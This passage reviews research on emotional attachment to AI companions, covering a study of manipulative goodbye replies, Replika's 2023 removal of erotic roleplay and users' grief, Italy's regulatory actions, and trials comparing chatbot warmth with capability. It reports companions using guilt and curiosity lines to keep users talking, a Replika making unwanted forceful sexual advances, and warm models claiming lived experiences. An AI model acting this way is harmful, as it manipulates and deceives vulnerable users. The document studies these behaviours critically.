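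To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six fixed replies, five of them based on the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read the same five manipulative replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

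| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

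The 14-fold figure refers to messages after the curiosity line, though the averages in the table give a ratio nearer 16. People sent between three and four more messages and stayed about 80 seconds longer. That is little time for one person, but it could add up across millions of goodbyes.

Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" line, and anger explained some of the extra messages in all five manipulative conditions. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. The guilt result weakens the idea that users stay because they feel responsible for a companion, at least after a single conversation. In a sample of those who kept writing, 75% repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, including one person who told Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

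Everyone had used the same model, so the fixed reply to the goodbye caused the difference. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the curiosity line worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It didn't need much of a relationship to work, so the extra messages are poor evidence of attachment.

All of these participants were paid, and none had used the companion before or came back for a second conversation. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year might feel guilt that these participants didn't, or might have learned to ignore its pleas. Companies have little reason to wait to find out, because the curiosity line kept people talking longest without making them more likely to say they would quit. A firm that judged its chatbot by CPS would count that line as an improvement.

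## What happened when Replika changed its companions?

In February 2023, Replika companions stopped flirting with their users. Luka, the company that runs the app, had not warned them. Some users had talked with the same companion for years, while the people who said goodbye to Jessie had known it for only 15 minutes. The app kept working, but many users said they had lost someone.

### From a dead friend's messages to a virtual partner

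Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, first built chatbots that recommended restaurants and forecast the weather, but both failed, according to New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams*. In 2015 her best friend died in an accident, and she used his text messages to build a bot that imitated their conversations. Other people wanted something similar, and Kuyda told The Washington Post that she had discovered a demand for "a nonjudgmental friend that people can talk to 24/7".

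Early versions of Replika combined scripts, stored replies and neural networks, and had no avatar. In Roll to Disbelieve's *Strange course changes in Replika have users upset and confused*, an early user recalled that conversations were repetitive and that the companion often forgot the topic. Luka later made more use of language models, but not the most advanced ones. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Post described Replika as having older technology and a dedicated following.

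Garante privacy, Italy's data-protection regulator, describes some of how Replika worked in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), based on Luka's explanation. The model based each reply on the latest messages in the conversation. Users could label replies with terms such as "love", "funny" or "meaningless". Luka used these labels, with snippets of the conversations, to refine the model, so what users enjoyed partly shaped how Replika talked.

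By early 2023 Replika had 2 million users, and 250,000 of them paid for it, according to *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023). For about $70 a year, a user could make the companion a romantic partner and talk to it by voice. Roughly half of all users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

### Bonds with a forgetful companion

Marita Skjuve and colleagues interviewed Replika users for *My Chatbot Companion* (2021). They found that relationships usually began with curiosity and deepened as people came to trust the chatbot and tell it more about themselves. Bonds also formed gradually, over 12 weeks, in the later interview study. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) cites Skjuve's interviews among several studies in which users said Replika made them less lonely or improved their well-being.

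Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and her colleagues looked for harm in 582 Reddit posts about Replika from 2017 to 2021. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), their main finding was that some users depended on Replika emotionally in ways that resembled dysfunctional relationships between people.

These posts can't show how common dependence was, and De Freitas and colleagues point out that such studies can't establish whether the app caused users' problems or attracted people who already had them. But all of the posts predate ChatGPT, so some people already depended on a companion that could lose track of the conversation.

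### What Italy ordered and what Luka did

Some users did not want a sexual companion. L.C. Kent, a survivor of domestic violence, told The Washington Post that he had avoided sexual conversations with his Replika, Mack. In 2021 Mack became forceful anyway and told him, "I'm going to make you do whatever I want to you." He stopped using it soon afterwards. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* cites a January 2023 Vice report that Replika was making unwanted sexual advances to users. Luka began filtering some conversations that month, according to the blogger giovanh's *replika your money or your wife* (2023).

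On 2 February, the president of the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, signed an urgent order requiring Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy (Garante privacy, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, 2023). The authority announced the order the next day. It had found that Replika did not check people's ages when they signed up or block those who said they were children. It was also concerned that features meant to improve people's moods could increase the risks to vulnerable users.

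The order took effect as soon as Luka received it, and Luka blocked access from Italy. Luka had 20 days to report what it had done, though some accounts mistakenly describe this as the deadline for complying.

Luka removed erotic roleplay worldwide, although the order did not require it to do so in Italy or anywhere else. Companions that had joined in now replied with lines such as "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users* reports that Luka issued no statement to prepare people. About a week later, the administrator of a Facebook group said the company had confirmed the end of erotic chat. On 12 February, Kuyda wrote that the filters were "here to stay".

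The changes lasted less than two months for existing users. On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to their original companions, with erotic roleplay restored. New users did not get this option. Kuyda said the only way to make up for existing users' loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

Kuyda told Tong that neither the Italian order nor pressure from investors had caused the removal. She said she wanted to set safety and ethical standards and had meant to draw the line at "PG-13 romance". The Washington Post reported that efforts to reduce sexual content began before the order, which fits the filtering users noticed in January.

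De Freitas and colleagues nevertheless describe the removal as a response to Italy, and one of Luka's letters partly supports this. On 31 March, the company told the Garante what it had done in response to the order, and listed its new restriction of adult conversations to people active on 1 February. The public record doesn't show whether Luka hurried an existing plan when the regulator acted or listed a change it would have made anyway.

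Kuyda also said that Luka had "never promised any adult content". But PC Gamer describes advertisements from late 2022 that offered "NSFW pics" and "hot roleplay". Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that sexual roleplay was part of the business model because it increased subscriptions. He was then running another chatbot company, so he had a competitor's interest in criticising Luka. Kuyda disputed his account and said the advertisements accompanied a short experiment. Still, people who had seen the advertisements had reason to think they were paying for a sexual partner, and some of their anger may have been about losing a feature they had paid for.

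### Users who said they were grieving

Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker, had spent three years with a companion called Lily Rose and had "married" it in the app. After the change, he told Tong that Lily Rose was "a shell of her former self". He said the worst part was the isolation, because he did not know how to tell people he was grieving.

T.J. Arriaga, a musician, had confided in his companion, Phaedra, about the deaths of his mother and sister. When Phaedra turned down his advances, he recognised "that feeling of loss again". Tine Wagner, a homemaker in Germany, told the Post that she had always known AI was "nothing more than a sophisticated word generator". She tried talking to her companion for a few more days, but she found it different and deleted it, and she said she felt lost.

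In these accounts, people sought comfort from a particular companion and suffered when it changed. Moderators of the main Reddit community responded to the distress by posting suicide-prevention resources, according to Vice's *'It's Hurting Like Hell'* (2023). Kuyda told the Post that those affected were a "vocal minority".

### Measuring the reaction

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Reddit's Replika communities in January and February 2023. Posts rose from 93 a day before 3 February to 374 a day from then on. Before the change, software that classifies the tone of text found about as many positive posts as negative ones. Afterwards it found 60 positive posts a day and 141 negative ones, a large gap of 1.16 standard deviations. "Joyful" posts also increased, mostly because the software labelled jokes, nostalgia and tips for getting around the filter as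 joyful.

Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. *Alignment Is Not Enough* presents this fivefold rise alongside the claim that the paper gave the first causal evidence that changing an app can harm mental health. Comparing posts before and after one date can't establish that the change caused harm. News of the Italian order broke on the same date, and some users feared that regulators would ban the technology. The moderators' suicide-prevention post may have led people to mention their own mental health, and the dispute may have drawn in people who rarely posted. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, about five times the number mentioning mental health problems.

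In April and May 2023 the researchers surveyed 145 users in the United States and Canada who had noticed the change. 88% regarded their Replika as a partner, and 81% had restored the original. Those who agreed more strongly that it was "not the same Replika" also reported more mourning (a regression coefficient of 0.67) and more harm to their mental health (0.53). The researchers call the belief that the companion has become someone else "identity discontinuity". But they recruited people from Replika's Reddit communities during a loud dispute, so users who weren't bothered by the change were unlikely to take part. They also asked participants to recall how they had felt weeks earlier.

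The paper's best-known claim comes from another survey, of 101 Replika users. According to the abstract, users feel closer to their companion than to "even their best human friend", but participants were asked about a close friend, not their best one. They ranked only family members above Replika for closeness, support and satisfaction. Only 37% considered Replika a partner, so the result doesn't come only from people in romances. However, the participants were all enthusiastic enough to join a community about the app.

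The researchers also asked 120 users to imagine losing Replika and six other things for good. With Kuyda's help, they advertised this survey in Replika's official communities.

| Imagined loss | Expected mourning (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Pet | 75 |
| Replika | 64 |
| Favourite game character | 55 |
| Favourite app | 54 |
| Favourite voice assistant | 53 |
| Favourite car | 52 |
| Favourite brand | 47 |

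Users expected to mourn Replika more than any other technology, by 0.32 to 0.57 standard deviations, but less than a pet. They expected to be about as disappointed to lose their favourite app as to lose Replika (75 out of 100 for both), so the higher mourning score suggests something more than disappointment at losing a useful program. But they also gave a car a mourning score of 52, so they must have been using "mourn" to cover some fairly mild feelings.

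A longer version of the paper describes seven studies and begins with the Reddit posts. A shorter one describes five, begins with the surveys about closeness and expected mourning, and omits the survey of the 145 users who had noticed the change. The shorter version therefore presents the hypothetical loss before the real one and includes less of what users said about the change.

### Becoming someone else

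The idea of identity discontinuity comes from research on how people decide whether someone is still the same person. People usually give more weight to changes in moral character or personality than to lost memories, and relatives of people with diseases such as dementia judge similarly. By this reasoning, a Replika that became cold could seem like a stranger even if it kept its name and memories, while one that forgot an old conversation might still seem like the same companion.

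De Freitas and colleagues tested the idea in three experiments with users of various companion apps. Participants imagined an update to their companion and rated two statements about mourning the original. In the "cold" condition, the companion rejected attempts to spend time together but otherwise thought and acted as before. The table compares responses to each update with those of a control group whose companion had not changed.

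| Participants analysed | Imagined update | Mourning after the update (0–100) | Mourning with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | Turns cold; user has the free version | 45 | 8 |
| 340 | Turns cold; user has bought a lifetime subscription | 59 | 16 |
| 320 | Turns cold; no way to go back | 51 | 8 |
| 320 | Turns cold; company offers to restore the original | 39 | 16 |
| 302 | Understands language and emotional context better | 21 | 14 |
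| 302 | Talks to over 8,000 other users and loves over 600 of them | 40 | 14 |

Coldness accounted for about 61% of the variation in mourning scores in the first experiment, a very large effect. The offer to restore the original reduced mourning by 12 points, or 0.44 standard deviations, but not to the level of the control group. If these ratings are a guide, Luka's decision to give existing users their companions back would have helped but not undone all the harm.

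The last experiment is the most relevant to capability. Better language skills raised mourning by only about 7 points, though they made the companion seem less like the original, raising the score for identity discontinuity from 18 to 46. People can evidently feel that a companion has changed without missing the old one much. They minded far more when the change affected their relationship.

People's reactions to the companion that loved 600 other people are harder to explain by conversational form. Its affection was no longer exclusive, but nothing in the scenario suggested that it would talk to the participant any differently. People therefore seem to care about what a companion's words mean as well as how they sound.

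Because the researchers assigned the scenarios at random, we can be confident that the scenarios caused the differences in the ratings. But the participants were imagining a loss, and people can be wrong about how they would feel. The experiments also don't prove that identity discontinuity causes mourning, as the researchers propose. Participants rated the two at the same time, so someone who was upset may have been more willing to agree that the original had "ceased to exist". In the experiment on restoring the companion, the researchers also departed from the statistical model they had registered in advance.

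### What Italy punished

On 22 June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend its block if Luka met conditions including an age check and a clearer privacy policy. Luka had promised that users in Italy would have no sexual conversations once the service returned, although a paid version would include romance. The regulator announced a €5 million fine in Garante privacy's *AI* (2025), a press release of 19 May 2025. It found that in February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for using personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no way to verify users' ages. Kuyda, however, had told the Post that Replika had used some form of age verification since 2018.

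The regulator found that Luka's newer age checks were still deficient, and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model. The regulator said in its press release that an appeal was pending. It had fined Luka over data protection, not for encouraging people to become attached to a companion or for changing that companion without warning.

### The app remained, but its manner changed

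Users in Italy lost Replika entirely, while users elsewhere lost only some of its behaviors. Comparing the two groups could have shown whether people suffer more when a companion disappears or when it stays but rejects them. De Freitas and colleagues did not make that comparison, and their survey of people who had noticed the change covered only the United States and Canada.

The reaction outside Italy is still good evidence that conversational form matters. The service stayed open and the companions could still hold a conversation, but users complained that their companions had become distant or dismissive. Some said the rejection reminded them of abusive relationships. The loss of sexual roleplay was only part of what upset users. The association between identity discontinuity and mourning also appeared among the 17 survey respondents who described their Replika as a friend or were waiting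 to see how things went, although this is a very small sample.

But the update may also have reduced what the companions could do. One respondent wrote that hers "seemed to have a higher IQ before the change", and another described the new replies as "sometimes incongruous". As with Xiaoice's filter, the update therefore does not isolate the effect of the companions' manner.

Many users demanded their old companions back, even though ChatGPT, a more capable chatbot, had been free to use for two months. Some ChatGPT users later did the same when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. But ChatGPT was a poor substitute for anyone who wanted a romantic partner, so Replika's users might have accepted a more capable chatbot if it had been equally affectionate.

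Butterworth found a different substitute in role-playing by text with a woman he met on a forum for people trying to understand the change. She was mourning her own chatbot. In their role-play, she was a wolf and he was a bear.

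## Do experiments favour capability or conversational form?

Luka may have changed its companions' abilities along with their manner, but researchers can vary one at a time by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. No experiment has yet done this properly for both warmth and ability, though several have done part of it, beginning with a scripted exercise coach in the early 2000s.

### What a decisive experiment would need

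The ideal experiment would randomly assign people to warm or cold versions of at least two models of different strength. Form would matter if people grew more attached to the warm version of each model, and capability would matter if they grew more attached to the stronger model in both its warm and cold versions. Warmth might also increase attachment only with the stronger model, which an experiment with a single model could not detect.

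The experiment would have to last weeks, because attachment forms slowly and novelty wears off quickly, as it did with Mitsuku. It would record what people say and what they do, such as whether they turn to the chatbot after a bad day or give up time to keep it. At the end, the researchers would take the chatbot away and see how people reacted.

Keeping warmth equal across models is hard because the same request can change one model much more than another. Kirk and colleagues wrote instructions that asked two commercial models for matching levels of relationship-seeking. Each full step raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1.83 points on a ten-point scale, but that of OpenAI's GPT-4o by only 0.78. To equalise warmth, researchers would need to have people rate the models in advance, then adjust the models until the ratings matched.

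### A scripted exercise coach, with and without small talk

In 2005 Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard published a trial of Laura, an animated exercise adviser built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. People talked with Laura on their home computers for about ten minutes a day over 30 days. Laura spoke only scripted lines, in a synthetic voice, and users answered by picking phrases from a menu.

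The designers used menus because software of the time could not understand free conversation well enough for small talk. With a menu, they could write a suitable reply to everything a user could say. In an earlier experiment with a virtual estate agent, a hidden person interpreted what users said, but users still felt that the program wasn't really listening, because it had a fixed stock of lines.

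Bickmore and Picard randomly assigned 101 people to three groups. One group had a coach that made small talk, joked, sympathised, addressed them as a friend would and referred back to earlier conversations. Another had the same coach giving the same advice with almost none of this. The third had the exercise programme without a coach.

People with the friendlier coach reported a slightly stronger bond, averaging 4.5 on a seven-point scale after a week and 4.6 near the end, compared with 4.3 both times for people with the businesslike coach. The difference in behaviour was much larger. In the last session, the menu offered "Bye" and "Take care Laura, I'll miss you", and 69% of the friendlier coach's group chose the second, compared with 35% of the other group. Two weeks after the sessions ended, the friendlier coach's group still expressed a stronger wish to keep working with it. Three participants,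 all from that group, had pleaded with the researchers to leave the system running.

This is good evidence that conversational form can strengthen a bond with a very simple program. But people gave up nothing by choosing the sentimental farewell, and some may have been politely returning the character's friendliness. The farewell comparison had fewer than 60 participants, and the researchers tested only for differences in the direction they expected, which makes a significant result easier to get. Only the friendlier coach mentioned what users had told it before, so it also seemed to have a better memory.

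The relational talk did not make people exercise more. Most of those interviewed found the conversations repetitive at some point in the month, and a few said the repetition reduced their motivation.

### One language model at five levels of warmth

Twenty years later, Kirk and colleagues made a similar comparison with a language model and about 20 times as many people. Their method required access to the model's internal workings, so they used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta that was far smaller than the leading systems.

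Each layer of a language model represents the conversation as long lists of numbers, which the next layer processes. Kirk and colleagues looked for another list, called a steering vector, that would push the model towards seeking a relationship when they added it to the numbers at a middle layer. They used about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with one that avoided a relationship. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. They left the rest of the model unchanged.

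The researchers then made four versions of the model by adding or subtracting the vector, and included the ordinary model in the trial as a fifth. Adding the full vector produced the warmest version, which expressed feelings, joked, talked about itself and claimed experiences that a program can't have had. Adding half of it produced a moderately warm version, and subtracting half or all of it produced two colder, more formal ones.

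Instructing the models would have been simpler than steering them, but users can override instructions. When users in Kirk and colleagues' simulated conversations asked for a different manner, for example by telling the model to act more like a tool, the scores of models that relied on instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Steered models' scores changed by less than a quarter of a point, though this test used stronger steering than the trial did. Another 297 people found that each increase in steering made the model seem warmer without making it noticeably less coherent.

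For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 British adults and gave each of the five versions to about 400 of them. They also decided at random whether each person would discuss personal matters or British policy, and whether the model would remember earlier sessions. Participants talked with the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

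The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. All the ratings use 100-point scales.

| Rating | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling that the model understands | +10.3 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
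| Likelihood of seeking AI company in future | +5.8 |

People did not find the warm versions more helpful, and the model's scores on most standard tests barely changed. Greater usefulness therefore can't easily explain why people were sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended. This is the strongest evidence so far that changing a chatbot's manner changes attachment, although the warm versions were also more inclined to agree with people.

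The six-point difference is modest, and part of it may come from the cold versions putting people off. Separation distress also rose by about two points a week across all versions, so the increase from the first week to the fourth was nearly as large as the increase from a warm manner. Much of this rise came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose the model.

Separation distress and the other signs of attachment peaked at the moderately warm setting and were lower at the warmest one. Kirk and colleagues suggest that extravagant emotion and claims of lived experience put people off, much as robots that look almost human can.

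What people talked about sometimes mattered more than how warm the model was. Those who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, and 6.7 points higher on comfort with sharing personal thoughts. Both gaps widened over the month. Someone might therefore find it harder to give up a cool assistant they consult about a divorce than a warm one they use to follow the news.

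Memory was the one ability that Kirk and colleagues varied. People rated the model 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember them when it had a memory, and 33 when it did not. But memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model, and its effects on attachment were mostly null. It made the model seem three points more like a friend, while warmth added more than 14 points. This counts against the idea that people become attached because a chatbot knows them, at least over 20 short conversations. Losing that memory might matter much more to someone who had confided in a chatbot for a year.

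The behavioural evidence is weaker than the questionnaire evidence. In total, 44% of participants stayed to say goodbye. This was most common at the moderately warm setting, but the overall difference between warm and cold versions was not significant. People may have said goodbye to warm and cold versions for different reasons. Nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions, so a few may have been hoping for a kinder ending. Warmth had no detectable effect on goodbyes after a single session, which is one reason to distrust 15-minute experiments.

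### Wanting more without feeling better

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their feelings changed over the month:

- 45% liked the model more and became sadder when conversations ended.
- 23% liked it less but became sadder when conversations ended.
- 18% liked it less and became less sad.
- 14% liked it more but became less sad.

The researchers call the second pattern a signal of dependency, but that label needs care because they classified people by the direction of change, not its size. Someone whose sadness rose from 10 to 12 while their enthusiasm fell slightly would fit the pattern, even though such small changes wouldn't suggest dependence on a chatbot.

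The pattern was also common among people who used the cold versions. Kirk and colleagues estimate that giving 23 people a warm version rather than a cold one would lead to one additional case. When they compared warm versions used for personal conversations with cold ones used for policy debates, the figure fell to 11. Warmth accounts for only a small part of the 23%. Still, if the pattern persists and is harmful, one extra case in every 11 users of a popular companion app would mean harm to many people.

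After four weeks, the researchers found no difference between the warm and cold groups in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). People felt slightly better straight after talking with a warm version, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. Those who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy.

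That last result does not mean that confiding harmed them. Compared with people who had one session, those who talked about personal matters for a month were no worse off, while those who debated policy were slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the people who talked about personal matters missed a benefit. But they did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions, so this comparison is less reliable than the others.

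The feeling of being understood also fell, by 1.7 points a week on average and faster with the warmer versions, while separation distress grew. In a good friendship, people would expect both to grow together.

### Newer models have also become warmer

Kirk and colleagues then measured relationship-seeking in 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They gave each model 100 prompts and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model behaved like Llama with the steering vector multiplied by slightly more than 0.25. That is about halfway between unsteered Llama and the setting that produced the most attachment.

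Another language model did the scoring, and the prompts came from a set written to reveal relationship-seeking, so these figures don't measure how warm the models are in ordinary requests, such as for a recipe. But the trend makes it much harder to learn about capability from history, because models became stronger and warmer over the same three years. If people formed closer bonds with the models of 2025 than with those of 2023, either change could have been responsible.

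### Three ways of talking with ChatGPT

A four-week trial of ChatGPT did not find the same effect of style. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. Participants also had open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations, and exchanged more than 300,000 messages in total. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

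None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. The conditions did change how the chatbot and its users behaved in conversation, so identical treatment can't explain the lack of significant effects.

Differences between the two trials could explain their different results. A neutral voice is still fairly friendly, while Kirk's coldest version avoided any relationship, so participants in the ChatGPT trial may have experienced a much smaller range of warmth. The ChatGPT trial could also easily have missed a six-point difference because its groups were smaller. If Fang and colleagues divided people evenly among the nine combinations of voice and topic, each had about 109 participants, whereas Kirk and colleagues could compare roughly 800 people who had warm versions with 800 who had cold ones. Finally, the trials measured different outcomes, emotional dependence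 in one and sadness at the end of a week's conversations in the other. Kirk's trial did not find that warmth affected loneliness either.

Still, the result limits how much we can claim about the effect of conversational form. Companies often present the choice between two pleasant voices as a matter of taste, and it may have little effect on the average user within a month.

Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Those who trusted the chatbot more or found it more socially attractive were more likely to be emotionally dependent on it. We can't tell whether heavy use caused the problems, because lonely people may have talked to it more.

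### What happened when ability changed instead

These trials mostly varied style and kept the model the same. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) did roughly the reverse with Woebot, the scripted therapy app. The researchers gave 81 people a version that used language models and 79 people the rule-based version for two weeks. Both versions had the same friendly character and led users through the same exercises.

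Users confirmed that the language-model version had restated their problem correctly 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rule-based version. Yet both groups ended with the same average bond score, 3.9 out of 5, and users of the rule-based version held slightly more sessions (12.7 against 10.7).

Participants also struggled to tell which version they had. In the language-model group 66% guessed correctly, but in the rule-based group only 34% did, as we would expect if about two-thirds of each group had guessed that they had the language model.

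If capability strongly affected bonds, such a large gain in understanding should have produced at least a hint of a difference. But the trial was too small to rule one out, and all the researchers worked for Woebot Health. The company also restricted the language model. Users never wrote to it directly, and the software checked each message and reply and steered people back to the exercise when they strayed from it. These limits left little chance to see what else the model could do. As with Woebot's earlier figures, the scale measures a working relationship, not distress at losing it.

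*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) allows a looser comparison. In one experiment, 54 people spent 15 minutes with a companion that ran on a version of GPT-3, and their loneliness fell by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale. In another, 314 people talked for 15 minutes a day for a week with a companion that ran on the more advanced GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. Their loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points a session, so the stronger model brought no more relief. However, the two groups differed, the researchers had toned down the second companion's enthusiasm, and the results concern brief relief from loneliness, which is different from attachment.

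Changing the chatbot's role seems to have made more difference. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, reports that a companion relieved loneliness more than a task-based assistant did, mainly because people felt heard. In another study it describes, texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person, but participants had briefly met their human partner face to face, which gave the human an advantage.

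*Structure Matters* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-day trial of three therapy chatbots built on GPT-4o, with 66 Farsi speakers. The most elaborate chatbot divided the work among several specialised programs, guided users through 12 stages and kept a long-term memory. Another had the same therapeutic knowledge in a single set of instructions, and the third was close to plain GPT-4o. On a five-point scale, people rated the elaborate version nearly a point more natural than the single-instruction version. They did not rate it significantly higher for trust, empathy or memory, and the plain version had the highest average for empathy.

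Even the elaborate version's gain in naturalness may have come from its conversational form. Its messages averaged 230 characters, compared with 635 for the plain version, and it exchanged more of them with each user, so it sounded more like someone having a conversation than giving a lecture. This shows how hard it is to add components to a chatbot without also changing how it converses.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to varying capability and conversational form independently, but its experiment is also one of the shortest. The researchers instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and, separately, the same three levels of competence. Fifty-eight people, mostly students, tried all nine combinations and rated each after two exchanges. The table gives the change in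 their ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Warmth: minimal to medium | Warmth: medium to maximal | Competence: minimal to medium | Competence: medium to maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | +1.02 | +0.29 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Similar to me | +0.84 | +0.19 | +0.71 | +0.06 |
| Trustworthy | +0.54 | +0.06 | +1.97 | +0.34 |
| Useful | +0.67 | −0.14 | +2.56 | +0.45 |

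Warmth, but not competence, made the chatbot seem more human, which fits the way people respond to very simple programs. But both made people feel closer to it, so capability does matter to how people feel about a chatbot, at least on first acquaintance. Most of the improvement came from raising warmth or competence from minimal to medium. Beyond that, only competence made a further significant difference, increasing trust and usefulness.

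Two exchanges are far too few for attachment to form, and the participants knew that the chatbot's manner kept changing. The researchers also told a capable model to perform badly instead of using a weaker one, and people may react differently to a program that seems unhelpful than to one working at the limit of its ability.

Researchers have compared much larger numbers of models, but without users. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026) gave 32 models from 11 developers a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure adults' attachment styles, then had some of them hold supportive conversations with other models. The study cost about $2,500 in model fees. This kind of test may help developers compare how models behave, but it can't show which models users would miss.

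Set against the ideal experiment, each trial with human participants lacks something important.

| Trial | Did style vary? | Did ability vary? | Length | Behaviour recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bickmore and Picard | Yes | Only apparent memory | 30 days | Choice of farewell |
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes, at five levels | Only memory | 4 weeks | Staying to say goodbye |
| Fang and colleagues | Yes, by voice | No | 4 weeks | Amount of use |
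| Campellone and colleagues | Very little | Yes, within a fixed programme | 2 weeks | Sessions and messages |
| Elahimanesh and colleagues | Yes, as a side effect | Yes, on one underlying model | 8 days | Messages |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Yes | By instruction only | 18 exchanges | None |

### Does capability set a threshold?

The trials show that a chatbot's manner can change attachment even when its capability stays fixed. Because they did not vary capability, they cannot show whether it also matters. Capability could still matter in at least two plausible ways that are consistent with these results.

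Ability may matter mainly up to a threshold. Below it, a chatbot fails so often that people lose interest however warm it is, while above it, warmth can hold their interest and further ability adds little. This would explain why Mitsuku's appeal faded so fast and why Laura's users complained of repetition. It also fits the finding that ratings levelled off once Gemini's competence reached the medium setting. Llama-3.1-70B would be well above the threshold, so Kirk's participants would have responded mainly to its manner.

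Laura and the rule-based Woebot were much less capable than any modern language model, yet people reported bonds with both. How capable a chatbot must be for people to bond with it may depend on what they can ask of it. Laura's menus and Woebot's exercises kept people to subjects that a script could handle, whereas Mitsuku's open chat did not. If so, bonding depends on how often a chatbot visibly fails, and a narrow program can avoid failure with very little ability. Julien missed Julia despite its stock answers and talk of ice hockey, which suggests that some people also tolerate far more failure than others.

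If there is a capability threshold, the general-purpose assistants of late 2026 are almost certainly above it for ordinary conversation. A more capable model would then draw no more attachment than its predecessor unless the developer also changed the model's conversational style.

### Does it amplify warmth?

Each improvement in capability might instead make the same warmth more effective. "That must have been hard" means more from a partner who has understood what was hard about it. A steering vector could change Llama's manner because Llama could already produce thousands of different replies that were kind and relevant, whereas ELIZA had only a short list.

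The best evidence for this view is that participants in Kirk's trial felt less understood each week. They talked every day with a model already well behind the leading ones, and perhaps they were discovering its limits. A stronger model might have kept surprising them with how well it followed their lives, and the bond might have deepened instead of turning into wanting without liking.

So far, though, there is no direct evidence of amplification. If capability amplified warmth, warmth should have had larger effects when Gemini was more competent, but Kadambi and colleagues found no significant interaction between warmth and competence for human-likeness, trust or similarity. Giving Llama a memory mostly did not strengthen attachment, and Woebot's bond score did not change when its understanding improved. Each test was short, small or limited to one narrow ability, so together they give reason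 to doubt that amplification is large but do not rule it out.

An experiment with three levels of ability could distinguish the possibilities. The invented numbers below show how many points a warm manner might add to separation distress for each kind of chatbot if users could ask it anything.

| If capability... | Scripted program | Older language model | Leading model of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
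| makes no difference to the effect of warmth | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| sets a threshold | 0 | +6 | +6 |
| amplifies warmth | +2 | +6 | +12 |

In the first row, capability could still raise attachment by the same amount for warm and cold chatbots. Kirk and colleagues have tested only the middle column, where the threshold and amplifier hypotheses predict the same result. Their predictions differ for the leading models that people now use, which no published trial has tested in this way.

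Capability could also increase attachment by making people use an assistant more often, even if no single conversation becomes more affecting. A nurse whose assistant can manage her rota, check her tax return and explain her son's homework has reasons to open it many times a day, and some evenings she may mention that a patient has died. The assistant would not have to be warmer than a less capable one for this to happen, because she would already have it open.

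This seems the most plausible way for capability to matter, because attachment is supposed to grow through repeated comfort, and effects that were absent after one session with Llama appeared after a month. Fang and colleagues found that heavier users were more dependent, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish the cause. Kirk's trial could not have detected such an effect, because the researchers decided how often people talked to the model and for roughly how long.

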